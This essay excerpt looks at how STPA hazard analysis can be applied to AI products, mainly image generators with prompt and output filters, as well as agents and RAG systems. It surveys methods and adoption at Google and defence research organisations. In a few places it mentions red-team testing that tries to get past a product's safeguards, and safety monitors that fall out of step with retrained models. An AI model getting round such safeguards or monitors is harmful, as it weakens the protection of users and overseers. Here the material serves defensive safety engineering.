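OpenAI also changed the filters for its next model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that loosening the filters for sexual content enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. It also lists added product safeguards, including refusals by ChatGPT. In STPA terms, this moves part of the constraint from the training data to the controls that act during a request. Because the generator was trained on more sexual pictures, a mistake by the serving code matters more. An analyst who studied only the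 data, or only the running product, would see only half of this change. There seems to be no comparable public measurement for a current generator.

The example control structure would not have led an analyst to this harm. It treats the generator as finished, and all its actions take effect after training. The data-processing scope of the 2023 study would have brought the analyst much closer, because it includes the choice of filter thresholds and the hazard of a training set that is not diverse. From these, an analyst could identify an unsafe control action: the product team sets the sexual-content filter to remove every doubtful picture when the collection shows women in sexual contexts more often than men. A likely loss scenario is that the team sees how many pictures were removed but not who was in them.

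An analyst might not write this, however. Rismani and colleagues published their study a year after OpenAI's account, and they acknowledge in the text that filtering too much can make the data less varied. But in their printed tables, the result of a filter that removes too much data is a training set that is too small. OpenAI's filters removed only about 5% of the data, so an analyst worried about size would have seen nothing wrong.

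## Where does the idea of a process model fail for trained components?

An analyst who judges a data filter only by how many pictures it removes has the wrong mental model of that filter. STPA is good at finding such errors in people and in ordinary software, where the equivalent of a mental model is the process model, the set of assumptions built into a controller about what it controls. It is much harder to say what a trained network's process model is, or whether the network has one that an analyst could use.

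An ordinary analysis relies heavily on the process model. The *STPA Handbook* illustrates this with the computer that controls an airliner's wheel brakes. For each of the computer's responsibilities, the analyst writes down what information the computer needs, and then which feedback could provide it.

| Responsibility | What the computer needs to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the crew asks for it | The crew has requested braking | Brake pedal |
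| Pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds and motion sensors |
| Brake automatically after landing | The aircraft has landed | Weight on the wheels |
| Brake automatically when the crew abandons a takeoff | The crew has rejected the takeoff | Angle of the throttle lever |

Each entry in the middle column is either true or false. An engineer can find the variable in the code, display it during a test and compare it with what the aircraft is doing. Thomas (2017), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, describes a flawed process model as inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect, and such flaws are fairly easy to look for here. A brake computer with no variable for a rejected takeoff has an incomplete model. One false variable alone can explain an accident, as in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

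### What a score leaves out

The example product's output filter gave the nurse's photograph a score of 0.8. The serving code stores that score in a variable, so in a narrow sense it has a process model that an engineer can read. But while an engineer can tell from "skidding: yes" that the brake computer is treating the car as skidding, they can't tell from 0.8 whether the filter responded to a breast, the soft morning light or something else in the picture.

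Without named variables, an analyst also can't go through every combination of values the way Thomas did for the train door. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour image consists of more than three million numbers, and none of them means much alone. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for networks that learn to steer machines, where covering every situation and every possible action would produce far too many combinations to compute.

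Some trained models are less opaque than others. The sepsis warning system in PHASE uses linear regression, so a developer can read the weight given to each clinical measurement. Stable Diffusion's original safety checker was also somewhat easier to interpret than most filters, because it compared each picture with a fixed list of concepts.

The rewriter is harder to analyse than the filters because it is itself a controller but has no labelled variable for "this user needs a leaflet illustration". An analyst can read its instructions and output but has to guess what connects them.

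The generator is even harder to model. Rismani and colleagues (2023) left its architecture out of their analysis because they found it challenging to break into components or to represent as a control structure. They described this as an active line of research.

Drawing a diffusion model's loop as a control loop wouldn't help an analyst much, even though each noise estimate depends on the result of the previous step. The loop moves the picture towards something that fits the prompt, and no part of it is responsible for keeping nudity out. Analysts derive process model variables from a controller's responsibilities, as with the brake computer, so without a responsibility they have nothing to derive a variable from.

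### The beliefs behind a threshold

The people who set a filter's threshold do hold beliefs that an analyst can examine, and a mistaken belief can make a working filter unsafe.

Suppose the safety team decides that releasing an unsafe picture is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Let *p* be the chance that a particular picture is unsafe. Releasing it then has an average cost of 19*p*, and blocking it has an average cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is the better choice when

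19*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/20, or 5%.

The filter outputs a score, from which the team has to work out *p*, the probability that the picture is unsafe. Suppose tests show that a certain score is three times as common among unsafe pictures as among harmless ones. That score triples the odds that a picture is unsafe. If 1% of all pictures are unsafe, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, so *p* is 2.9%. If 3% are unsafe, the odds rise from 3:97 to 9:97, so *p* is 8.5%.

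| | 1% of pictures are unsafe | 3% of pictures are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a picture with this score is unsafe | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Cost of releasing 1,000 such pictures | 559 | 1,613 |
| Cost of blocking 1,000 such pictures | 971 | 915 |
| Better choice | Release | Block |

One unit of cost is one harmless picture blocked. The filter, the score, the code and the costs are the same in both columns. If the team chose the threshold when 1% of pictures were unsafe and the share has since risen to 3%, the serving code will release pictures that it should block. Only the team's belief about the traffic is wrong. Reading the code won't reveal the mistake, because the code contains the threshold but not the 1% figure used to choose it.

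More generally, let *s* be the share of pictures that are unsafe, and let *L* be how many times more common a score is among unsafe pictures than among harmless ones. The product should block when

*L* > (1 − *s*) / (19*s*).

If 1% of pictures are unsafe, the score has to be 5.2 times as common among unsafe pictures as among safe ones. If 3% are unsafe, it has to be only 1.7 times as common. The unsafe share can also be much lower than a team expects, because an earlier filter has removed most of the bad requests. In the earlier example of a chain of filters, 1% of prompts asked for prohibited images, but only about 0.06% of the pictures that reached the output filter were prohibited. *L* would then have to be about 85. A team that assumed 1% would withhold many harmless pictures for very little gain in safety.

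The team could check its belief by having people review a random sample of pictures before the output filter acts on them. Among 1,000 pictures, they should find about 10 unsafe ones if the share is 1% and about 30 if it is 3%, which is enough to tell the two apart. If the share is 0.06%, they would probably find one or none, and would need about 50,000 pictures to find 30. A team might reasonably decide that this is too expensive, but it would then be choosing its threshold partly by guesswork.

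The medical cases in PHASE also tend to attribute beliefs to people. When Rismani and colleagues explain how to trace a misdiagnosis, they class a deficiency in the model's training as an inadequate control algorithm. They use "incorrect process model" only for the clinician who doesn't understand the alert. In theory they give the insulin agent a process model, a map of its environment. But their seven loss scenarios for the artificial pancreas concern the agent's design and reward function, the glucose sensor and the pump. None describes a false belief held by the agent, such as that the patient has just eaten.

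### Labels that stand in for the harm

A filter learns from labels, which are only a substitute for the harm the product is supposed to prevent. Suppose reviewers follow their instructions correctly and label 1,000 medical photographs as "nudity". A filter trained on them will give the nurse's picture a high nudity score. This happens even when the training software works correctly, because the label doesn't distinguish a breast examination from pornography.

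The sepsis analysis in PHASE contains an example of the same problem. The system is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. Rismani and colleagues list among the hazards a training set with information that exists only because a doctor already suspected one. If a doctor orders a test because a baby looks unwell, the order itself predicts sepsis quite well. A model that learned from such orders could do well on old records but be of little use as an early warning.

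Ordinary sensors can also measure the wrong thing. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator lamp made a relief valve appear closed when it was stuck open, although the lamp was working as designed. Engineers can fix this kind of fault by measuring the valve's position directly. Nobody has anything comparable to measure for "this picture degrades the person it shows", so even a better label would not be a direct measurement.

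Some safety methods do examine the labelling. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that uses a trained network to find its dock. It analyses labelling separately and finds that labellers' mistakes could make the network less accurate. It calls such faults latent hazards, because a bad label can't damage the vehicle until the network acts on what it learned. This approach catches wrong labels, but an analyst would have to add a separate check for labels that are correct yet measure the wrong thing, for example by asking a nurse to review pictures the filter withheld.

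### When the inputs or the model change

A prompt filter can become worse even if nobody changes it. In their FMEA, Rismani and colleagues list failure to update filters over time as one reason a prompt filter might miss inappropriate language. If people start using a new slang word for a drug, the filter still has the code and weights it launched with, but its training data didn't include the word. An engineer can test a worn brake sensor against a good one, but somebody has to know about the new word to find the gap in the filter.

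Other stages of the pipeline can change a filter's inputs much faster than slang does. A change to the rewriter can invalidate the safety team's knowledge of a filter within an afternoon. Thinking mode probably changed the inputs to the filters in OpenAI's Images 2.0 in this way.

Updating the filter can cause trouble as well, even when the new version is better. Suppose the old output filter gives 950 of 1,000 unsafe test pictures a score above the threshold of 0.7. The retrained version separates unsafe pictures from harmless ones more accurately, but its scores run lower. It puts only 900 of the unsafe pictures above 0.7, and 970 above 0.6, with no more false alarms at 0.6 than the old version had at 0.7. If the team installs the new filter and leaves the threshold alone, twice as many unsafe pictures get through as before. (These numbers are invented.)

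The control structure diagram is the same before and after such an update, so an analyst who reviews only the diagram has no reason to reopen the analysis. Rismani and colleagues saw this kind of cause repeatedly in their cases. They describe retraining, updates and wider use that outpace the existing safeguards, and call this a class of loss scenario unique to AI systems. "Unique" is a little strong, since Thomas's 2017 diagram of ordinary control loops already includes changes over time. But trained components change unusually often, and in ways that are unusually hard to foresee. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyses coding agents inside an AI company, also lists safeguards that no longer match the deployed model as a hazard.

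PHASE suggests recording changes in a model's internal representation as changes to the process model. This is sensible as bookkeeping, but a developer who retrains a filter usually can't say what changed in its representation. An analyst would do better to ask which version is running, which data trained it and how it did on a fixed set of test pictures, all of which the developer can report.

### One prompt, several outputs

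Ordinary control software normally does the same thing whenever its process model is the same. A classifier usually does too, giving the same picture the same score, but rewriters and generators often produce different outputs from the same input.

Suppose the rewriter turns the nurse's request into a line drawing in 19 of 20 attempts and into a photograph in the other one. The nurse's text, the rewriter's instructions and the rewriter itself are identical each time. In the fourth step of an STPA, the analyst looks for a false assumption in the controller's process model that would explain the photograph, but the same information also led to the 19 line drawings. The difference comes from the random numbers that the software uses to choose among likely next words. An engineer can make the result repeatable by fixing those numbers in advance, but that doesn't explain the result, and a slightly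 different request might still produce a photograph.

Random outputs also make testing slower. A tester who runs the nurse's request once will miss the photograph 95% of the time. After 20 runs, the chance of having missed it is still 36% (0.95²⁰). Getting that chance below 5% takes about 60 runs for this one prompt, and the product has to handle millions of different prompts.

STPA can accommodate a trained component's probabilistic behavior if the analyst adds a rate to the unsafe control action (UCA), for instance "the rewriter specifies a photograph in more than 1% of rewrites when the user needs a leaflet illustration". STPA usually leaves out probabilities, but it is hard to see how else to write a requirement that a tester could check. In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are probabilistic and advise analysts to think carefully about the type and context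 of each UCA, but they don't suggest stating a rate.

### Writing down the four conditions in PHASE

PHASE defines a process model in more detail, as four conditions that a controller has to meet. The goal condition is the controller's goal and the limits within which it must achieve it. The action condition is what the controller can do. The observability condition is the real-time information it needs, and the model condition is its broader understanding of the controlled process and of how the control structure acts on that process.

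The conditions help with the threshold example because they separate things that a single number like 0.7 combines. For the decision to release or withhold a picture, a team could fill them in like this:

| Condition | Entry for the example product |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep unsafe pictures from users, and treat one unsafe release as being as bad as 19 wrongful blocks |
| Action | Release the picture or withhold it |
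| Observability | The output filter's score |
| Model | 1% of the pictures that reach the filter are unsafe; this score triples the odds; both figures come from tests with the current rewriter, generator and filter |

A reader of the last row can ask who measured the 1% and when, and can see that a new rewriter puts the whole row in doubt. The value judgement is in the first row, where a manager or an outside critic can dispute the factor of 19 without knowing anything about classifiers.

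There isn't much evidence that analysts use the conditions this way. Rismani and colleagues define them in the guideline, but the written summaries of their three case studies don't fill them in for any controller. The idea should transfer easily to an image pipeline's serving code and safety team, but it works less well for the rewriter. An analyst can get the rewriter's goal from its instructions, and can list its possible actions and the text it receives. The model condition would have to state, for example, what a Finnish living room looks like in the rewriter's process model, and its developers don't know that until they see what it writes.

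### DeepSTPA

If the beliefs that matter arise during training, the analysis could start there. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers on STPA for systems with trained components, most often self-driving vehicles. Only two modelled how people developed the system as well as how it operated, and none looked inside the trained model.

DeepSTPA adds control loops for preparing the data, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the network into its layers. The published demonstration applies the method to an automatic emergency brake controlled by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take.

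An ordinary STPA of this brake finds that the network may not send the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA finds further problems behind that one:

- a developer designs an incomplete reward function, perhaps by forgetting a secondary goal;
- a developer chooses the wrong settings for training;
- a layer looks at the input too coarsely and loses detail;
- the network's estimate of how good an action is differs from the true value.

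The entries about developers are useful, and they describe real control actions by people who could have acted differently. The entries about layers describe causes of a bad braking signal, so they belong in the fourth step. They also don't provide a process model, because none of them describes how the network represents the state of the road. Knowing that a layer processes its input too coarsely may still help an engineer redesign it.

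The remedies Qi and colleagues recommend are also fairly general: more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, extra intermediate rewards, and replaying past experience during training. Their description of the training stage already includes replay settings. A competent developer would probably have considered all four remedies without a hazard analysis.

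Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of an emergency brake, rating both analyses on six attributes. They rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive at identifying hazards and causes and STPA as partial, but they also rated DeepSTPA as more expensive and more difficult. These are the inventors' own ratings, unsupported by a hazard count or an independent analyst. The result was also nearly inevitable, as they more or less concede, because a diagram with more control actions gives an analyst more UCAs to find.

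The part of DeepSTPA that covers development would transfer to an image pipeline with few changes, because filters, rewriters and generators all go through data preparation, training and evaluation. An analyst could write, for example, that the data team provides a single "nudity" label when hospitals will use the product. Qi and colleagues also applied DeepSTPA to an object detector on an underwater vehicle. The detector is closer to an image filter than a brake is, but they published that analysis only on their project's website.

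The layer-by-layer part looks less promising because a modern generator has many layers, and developers who use another company's filter can't see the filter's layers.

### RL-STPA

Senczyszyn and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach with RL-STPA. They divide the network's task into phases rather than trying to draw what happens inside the network. They test each phase under increasingly difficult conditions and use the failures to limit where people may use the system. They then change the training and repeat the tests.

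They tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. A network trained over 20 million time steps flew the whole mission, which they divided into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results concern obstacle avoidance. With one tree in the way, the success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
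| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. The runs that Senczyszyn and colleagues describe had 20 flights each, so the drop from 55% to 40% would be only three flights and could be chance. The drop from 100% to 55% is much too large to be chance.

In the easiest condition, with a single tree and no wind, the drone got past the tree on every flight but sometimes came closer than the required 0.25 metres. Coming too close is the first hazard on the study's list. A test that counted only whether the drone got past the tree would have given it a perfect score, even though it was repeatedly in a hazardous state. The same thing can happen with an image filter when developers measure its agreement with a label that doesn't quite match the harm.

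Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe in conditions close to the baseline, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. This is hard to accept, because the drone broke the distance rule with no wind at all and failed about one flight in 20 at 4.5 m/s. In response to the failures, they added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they don't report whether the retrained drone did better.

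Dividing the task by time would not help much with an image filter, which takes one picture and returns one score. An analyst could instead divide its work by content, such as medical pictures, fashion, art and news. Making conditions gradually harder transfers better. A team could test a filter on every combination of five languages, four visual styles and three generator versions. With 100 unsafe pictures for each of the 60 combinations, or 6,000 in total, it could estimate a catch rate of 95% in each combination to within about 4 percentage points. The tests might lead to a rule against using the filter with untested generator versions.

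Setting a safe limit is easier for a drone, though, because an operator can measure the wind before takeoff. An image product can identify the language of a prompt and the version of its generator, but it has no good way to measure whether an input is unlike anything in the tests. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method. It can find correlations between conditions and failures, but a true causal understanding of the network's decisions "remains limited".

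### Could interpretability supply the missing variables?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes internally, so it might give analysts the readable variables they lack. To build a probe, researchers record the network's internal numbers for many pictures and train a small classifier to predict something about each picture from those numbers, such as whether it shows a medical setting. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the internal numbers down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. Researchers name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. They have used sparse autoencoders on diffusion models as well as language models.

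Suppose researchers did this with the example product's output filter and found features for bare skin, beds and soft light but none for medical settings. This result would be useful for the fourth step of an STPA because it would look much like an incomplete process model, explain why the filter gave the nurse's photograph such a high score, and suggest which pictures to add to the training data.

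The researchers would still need to show that the filter uses these features, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. They could switch off the feature for bare skin and rerun the filter on 1,000 medical pictures that it had wrongly flagged. If 700 of them then scored below the threshold, the feature would explain most of the errors and leave 300 unexplained. The researchers would also have to check that each feature's name is accurate, since a feature that responds to bare skin in the pictures they looked at might also respond to sand or pale wood. They would have to repeat much of this work whenever the developers retrained the filter, which is when an analyst most needs to know what has changed.

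Filters based on language models can generate explanations of their verdicts in plain English, but a plausible explanation may not give the reason that determined the verdict. An analyst can test a stated reason by changing the thing it mentions. If the stated reason for refusing a picture was "the person appears to be a child", the analyst can replace that person with an obvious adult and see whether the verdict changes.

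No published STPA appears to have taken its process model from inside a network. RL-STPA comes closest, since its procedure includes grouping situations by the network's internal activity and using interpretability techniques to find critical decisions. In the drone study, however, Senczyszyn and colleagues derived the three phases from the order of the mission and explained the failures from the flight paths. For now, interpretability is probably more useful for suggesting causes that an analyst can test than for listing variables like the brake computer's.

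Even if engineers could interpret a filter perfectly, the threshold problem would remain. The filter's variables would describe features of a single picture, such as bare skin, a hospital or an adult. They would not include the share of all pictures that are unsafe, or the judgement that an unsafe release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful block. An analyst would still have to get both from the safety team.

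## How do the findings become requirements, and do AI developers use the method?

An analyst may trace a bad threshold to a safety team's outdated figure, but the product becomes safer only if somebody changes the code, the tests or the way the team works. To get from findings to changes, the analyst inverts each unsafe control action (UCA) into a safety constraint, then uses the loss scenarios to help decide how to enforce it. Three UCAs from the example product need quite different kinds of enforcement.

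| UCA | Safety constraint | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriter adds prohibited content after the prompt filter has checked the user's text | The generator must not receive any text that the prompt filter has not passed | A rule in the serving code |
| The serving code shows a preview of a prohibited image before the output filter has finished | The serving code must not send any part of an image to the user until the output filter has passed the finished image | A test before each release |
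| The safety team does not set a new threshold when a retrained output filter replaces the old one | The safety team must confirm or change the threshold before a new filter goes into service | A team procedure |

### A code rule for rewritten prompts

Inverting the rewriter's UCA word for word gives "the rewriter must not add prohibited content after the check". Nobody can guarantee that, because the rewriter is a language model. The constraint in the table therefore falls on the serving code, which can enforce it in four steps:

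1. The code sends both the user's text and the rewritten text to the prompt filter.
2. It stores each score with a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes if even one letter changes.
3. Just before generation, it computes the fingerprint of the text it is about to send.
4. It starts generation only if it finds a stored score for that fingerprint and the score is below the threshold.

The third step detects changes made to a prompt after the check. If an engineer adds a component that appends "in watercolour" to every prompt after the check, the fingerprints stop matching and the product stops making pictures, so the engineers discover the mistake the same day.

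The rule also needs a fallback. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and "Venus in the style of Titian" scores 0.3 but its rewritten version scores 0.8. Refusing the request would leave the user with no image (H2), so the code could send the original text instead. The generator may still produce a nude, which the output filter would have to catch.

This rule works only if the generator receives text, which it doesn't in the open models that Park and colleagues tested.

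### A test for early previews

To test the preview constraint, engineers can replace the output filter with a dummy that ignores the image and returns a score the tester chooses. The dummy might wait ten seconds and then return 0.9. The product passes if no part of the image leaves the server during the wait or afterwards. In a second run, the dummy returns 0.1 and the image must arrive promptly, so that a product that never delivers anything fails the test.

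Testers can find further cases by considering each part of the control loop. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop session at MIT, sort loss scenarios into four classes according to where the loop fails. For the preview, the classes suggest these tests:

| What fails | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision, despite correct information | The serving code treats "no score yet" as a pass | The dummy never returns a score |
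| The information | The code attaches one picture's low score to another picture | The dummy scores two pictures at once and returns the results in reverse order |
| The delivery of the command | The code withholds the image, but an earlier preview command is still in a queue | The dummy returns 0.9 while a preview command is waiting |
| The controlled process | The storage server makes a public thumbnail of every image it saves | The tester tries to open the thumbnail before a score exists |

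The workshop example also gives each hazard two constraints, one to prevent it and one to make sure someone finds out if it happens anyway. For the preview, the second constraint could be "if an image reaches a user without a score, the product must remove it and alert the safety team".

### A procedure for thresholds

The threshold constraint falls on people. A short procedure would have caught the outdated threshold in the earlier example of a retrained filter:

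- Whoever installs a new filter, rewriter or generator notifies one named member of the safety team, the threshold's owner.
- The owner runs the new combination on a fixed set of unsafe pictures and a fixed set of harmless ones.
- The owner records the chosen threshold, the model versions, the assumed share of unsafe pictures and the date.
- The approval lapses after 90 days, or sooner if any of the models changes.

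The serving code can support this procedure by storing the threshold together with the model versions that the owner approved, and refusing to start with any others. This makes it impossible to forget the approval, but a busy owner can still sign without running the test.

### What ordinary software can guarantee

Serving code can guarantee conditions it can check directly, such as whether a score exists, which text it belongs to, whether it arrived before the release, and which filter produced it. The requirement "The serving code must not release a prohibited image" depends on the accuracy of the output filter, because the code can't check directly whether an image is prohibited. An engineer can therefore only test this requirement as a rate, such as "the filter must miss fewer than 1% of prohibited images".

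Showing that a filter meets such a limit takes many pictures. If the true miss rate were 1%, a filter would still catch all of 300 unsafe pictures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A run of 300 with no misses is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000. The test pictures also have to resemble those that reach the filter in the running product, and the result is weak evidence of how the filter will handle tricks that users invent later.

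A company can sometimes give up a feature to replace a constraint that depends on a classifier with one that code can guarantee. For example, enforcing "The product must not undress real people in uploaded photographs" requires one model that recognises real people and another that recognises sexualised edits. Code can enforce "The product does not accept uploaded photographs" without either model, but this also prevents harmless edits, such as removing a lamp post from a holiday picture.

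Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in a blog post that AI is a component and that engineers should "stop waiting for AI to be safe" and build safe systems around it (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). This is good advice for the order and timing of checks, but it helps less with content, because the code around an image generator can't recognise a degrading picture any better than the generator's filters can.

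### Enforceable rules for agents

The closest published work to such code rules is about agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software (tools). *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent reschedules the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that mentions the appointment.

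Doshi and colleagues started from what the people involved value, such as privacy and timely notice. They turned these values into losses, then requirements, and finally two rules precise enough for software to check. The privacy rule restricts the flow of data by requiring each email to leave out anything private to people other than its recipient. The notification rule fixes the order of tool calls by requiring the agent to email each attendee once, immediately after every change to an event.

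A program outside the agent would enforce the rules by intercepting each tool call. It could block the call, require another one, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm. To apply the privacy rule, the program would need a way to identify private data, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool carry labels showing what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy.

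They have demonstrated only part of this. They described the tools, labels and rules in Alloy, a language for checking designs with logic, and its analyser checked every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but none with them, and the modelled agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. They did not test a real agent, and they still planned to build the program that intercepts calls and to get toolmakers to supply the labels. If a calendar wrongly labelled the appointment's title "public", the rule would let it through, much as the serving code would release a picture that the output filter had wrongly scored 0.1.

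The STPA steps they describe also omit much of the method, including the control structure and the pass through the four types of UCA. Both rules are sensible, but a careful engineer might have written them without STPA, so the example is better evidence for enforcing requirements than for finding them.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 paper led by Hong, argues for hazard analysis of any product that uses machine learning. It proposes that language models do parts of a modified STPA while people oversee the critical steps. Hong and colleagues expect this to make the method usable by ordinary developers. It is a position paper with a worked example, and it does not test whether developers would use the process or whether their products would become safer.

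### What practitioners said about STPA in 2022

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies whose work was to assess or manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine advisers or analysts, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewees liked the structure of both STPA and FMEA, and several liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses. They were much less confident that their companies would adopt either method.

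The main obstacle was incentives. Companies reward product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, and a hazard analysis can delay both. Some of the people who assess a component have no power to change it, and teams can skip ethics review where it is optional. Time was also short. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product against misuse. A product manager thought that companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person" to do this work.

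Other obstacles concerned STPA itself. One researcher found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which is STPA's second step. An ethicist warned that control loops would represent social relationships poorly. Participants also questioned how either method would work for a system with no defined use or many different ones, and gave text-to-image models as one example. The 2023 image study avoided this problem by choosing a single use, a filmmaker's storyboards, but people would use a real product for other purposes too.

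These are first impressions, since the interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering. Their accounts of deadlines and incentives come from experience and deserve more weight than their guesses about STPA.

### How Google uses STPA

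Interview participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would try it. Google has since published some from site reliability engineering (SRE), the department that keeps its services running. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), a USENIX article, describes software that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service doesn't use all of it. The unsafe control action (UCA) is that the software reduces the quota below what the service needs. Inverting the UCA gives the safety requirement that the software must not reduce the quota below that level.

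Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that a UCA alone is "only partially useful", because engineers also need to know how it could happen. In 2021, the quota software received a figure for a critical service's usage that was too low, and calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. It held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice of it, and the reduction caused a significant outage. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the rule for adjusting quotas and much less to the information it relied on. The safety team in the example product makes a similar mistake when it carefully tunes a threshold using an old estimate of the share of unsafe pictures.

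At the MIT workshop in March 2026, Thomas and colleagues reported that one Google analysis found seven critical flaws in 26 engineer-hours, in a design that the company had already approved and was ready to ship. They say that fixing the flaws prevented an outage that would have affected every user in a region. They also report that STPA several times identified flaws that caused a major outage weeks later. Those predictions are impressive, but they also mean that finding a flaw did not always lead to a repair in time. The presenters did not report how many outages earlier analyses had missed, which a reader would need to know to judge the hit rate.

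Google met the obstacles described in the interviews too. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes in-house training that began in 2021 with a class of 40. Examples such as the Mars Polar Lander did not persuade software engineers, who couldn't see how the examples applied to their own systems. A three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own system. Google then started building a self-paced course with homework on the engineer's own product.

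It is hard to tell how widely Google uses the method. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google's SRE organisation has adopted STAMP, the theory behind STPA, but on its page about the subject, Google says that it is "exploring" STAMP. None of the talks and articles listed there has a title about image generation, although Google sells image generators.

### Other users, and the missing image developers

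No developer of an image generator appears to have published an STPA of its own product. The 2023 study had authors at Google Research, but they analysed a typical product. More broadly, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that all the leading AI companies had published safety frameworks by June 2025, but that none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. A company may do such an analysis without publishing it.

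Much of the published STPA work on systems with language models comes from organisations that work for the US military, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute's *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) uses the example of a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. One model turns text into numbers, a retrieval component uses them to find relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer.

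Schulker lists 17 UCAs, many of them for individual components. For example, the first model may supply its numbers too late, or the retrieval component may return irrelevant records. The image study had no entries like these, which cover what one component passes to the next while the system is running. However, many of Schulker's entries lack context. "LLM provides non-factual response", for instance, describes a bad result but not the conditions that produce it.

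The list was still useful for choosing tests. Schulker checked which UCAs the available performance measures covered. He found that some measures were unrelated to the losses, and he found nothing in the language-model literature that helped measure the security risks. An image developer could do the same check in an afternoon. For the example product, it would show several measures for unsafe pictures and none for whether a picture matches the request.

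The Software Engineering Institute has continued this work. *Ensuring Safety in AI/LLM Systems for Open-Source Intelligence* (Davison, Walsh and Lau) applies STPA to intelligence work with public sources, and in April the institute ran a public webcast on STPA for systems that include AI (Software Engineering Institute, 2026). Outside the institute, aerospace engineers have used STPA on a language-processing tool and on a system that processes images but does not generate them (Crombie, 2025).

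*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) goes further by linking hazards to tests. The paper, written at the research organisation MITRE for the US Defense Department, groups the hazards of language models that look up documents into six general scenarios, such as producing unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt. Experts rate each scenario for technical risk and effect on the mission, and a table then suggests tests based on how much access the testers have. For harmful content, testers with access to the model can run standard benchmarks, while those with only the finished product can try to get past its safeguards.

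They chose six scenarios partly because even experts found it very difficult to write a reasonably complete list of hazards from scratch, and because long lists overwhelmed the people who had to set priorities. A ready-made list solves both problems, but an analyst who starts from it may stop looking for hazards it doesn't include.

### How long it takes and how good the results are

Published estimates of the effort vary widely. The image study took 10 to 12 hours per scope, and Google found its seven flaws in 26 engineer-hours. Falzone and Treynor Sloss estimate that an analysis yielding hundreds of scenarios takes engineer-weeks. These figures probably leave out training. A three-day class for five engineers would take about 120 engineer-hours, more than four times the 26 that Google's analysis took.

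Some STPA projects take years and produce little. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a multi-year, government-funded STPA of an important information system. They scored it from 0 to 3 on 70 items from an STPA standard. Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and two did not apply. The team was talented and used STPA's vocabulary, but it had no formal training, no experienced facilitator and no plan for reviewing the work. The standard was not published until March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start.

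Thomas and Young conclude that the poor results came from incorrect and incomplete execution, and the scores support this. But Thomas helped develop STPA, and if every disappointing project is blamed on bad execution, no result can count against the method. The audit also shows that capable engineers can work for years on what they think is an STPA without noticing that they aren't following the method. That is a practical drawback of STPA, even if it isn't a flaw in the theory.

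An analysis can follow every step correctly and still miss things. The best evidence comes from *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), in which two teams applied security versions of STPA to the same imaginary system, a swarm of surveillance drones with AI controllers. The defenders used it to anticipate attacks and choose protections, while the attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, used it to find ways in.

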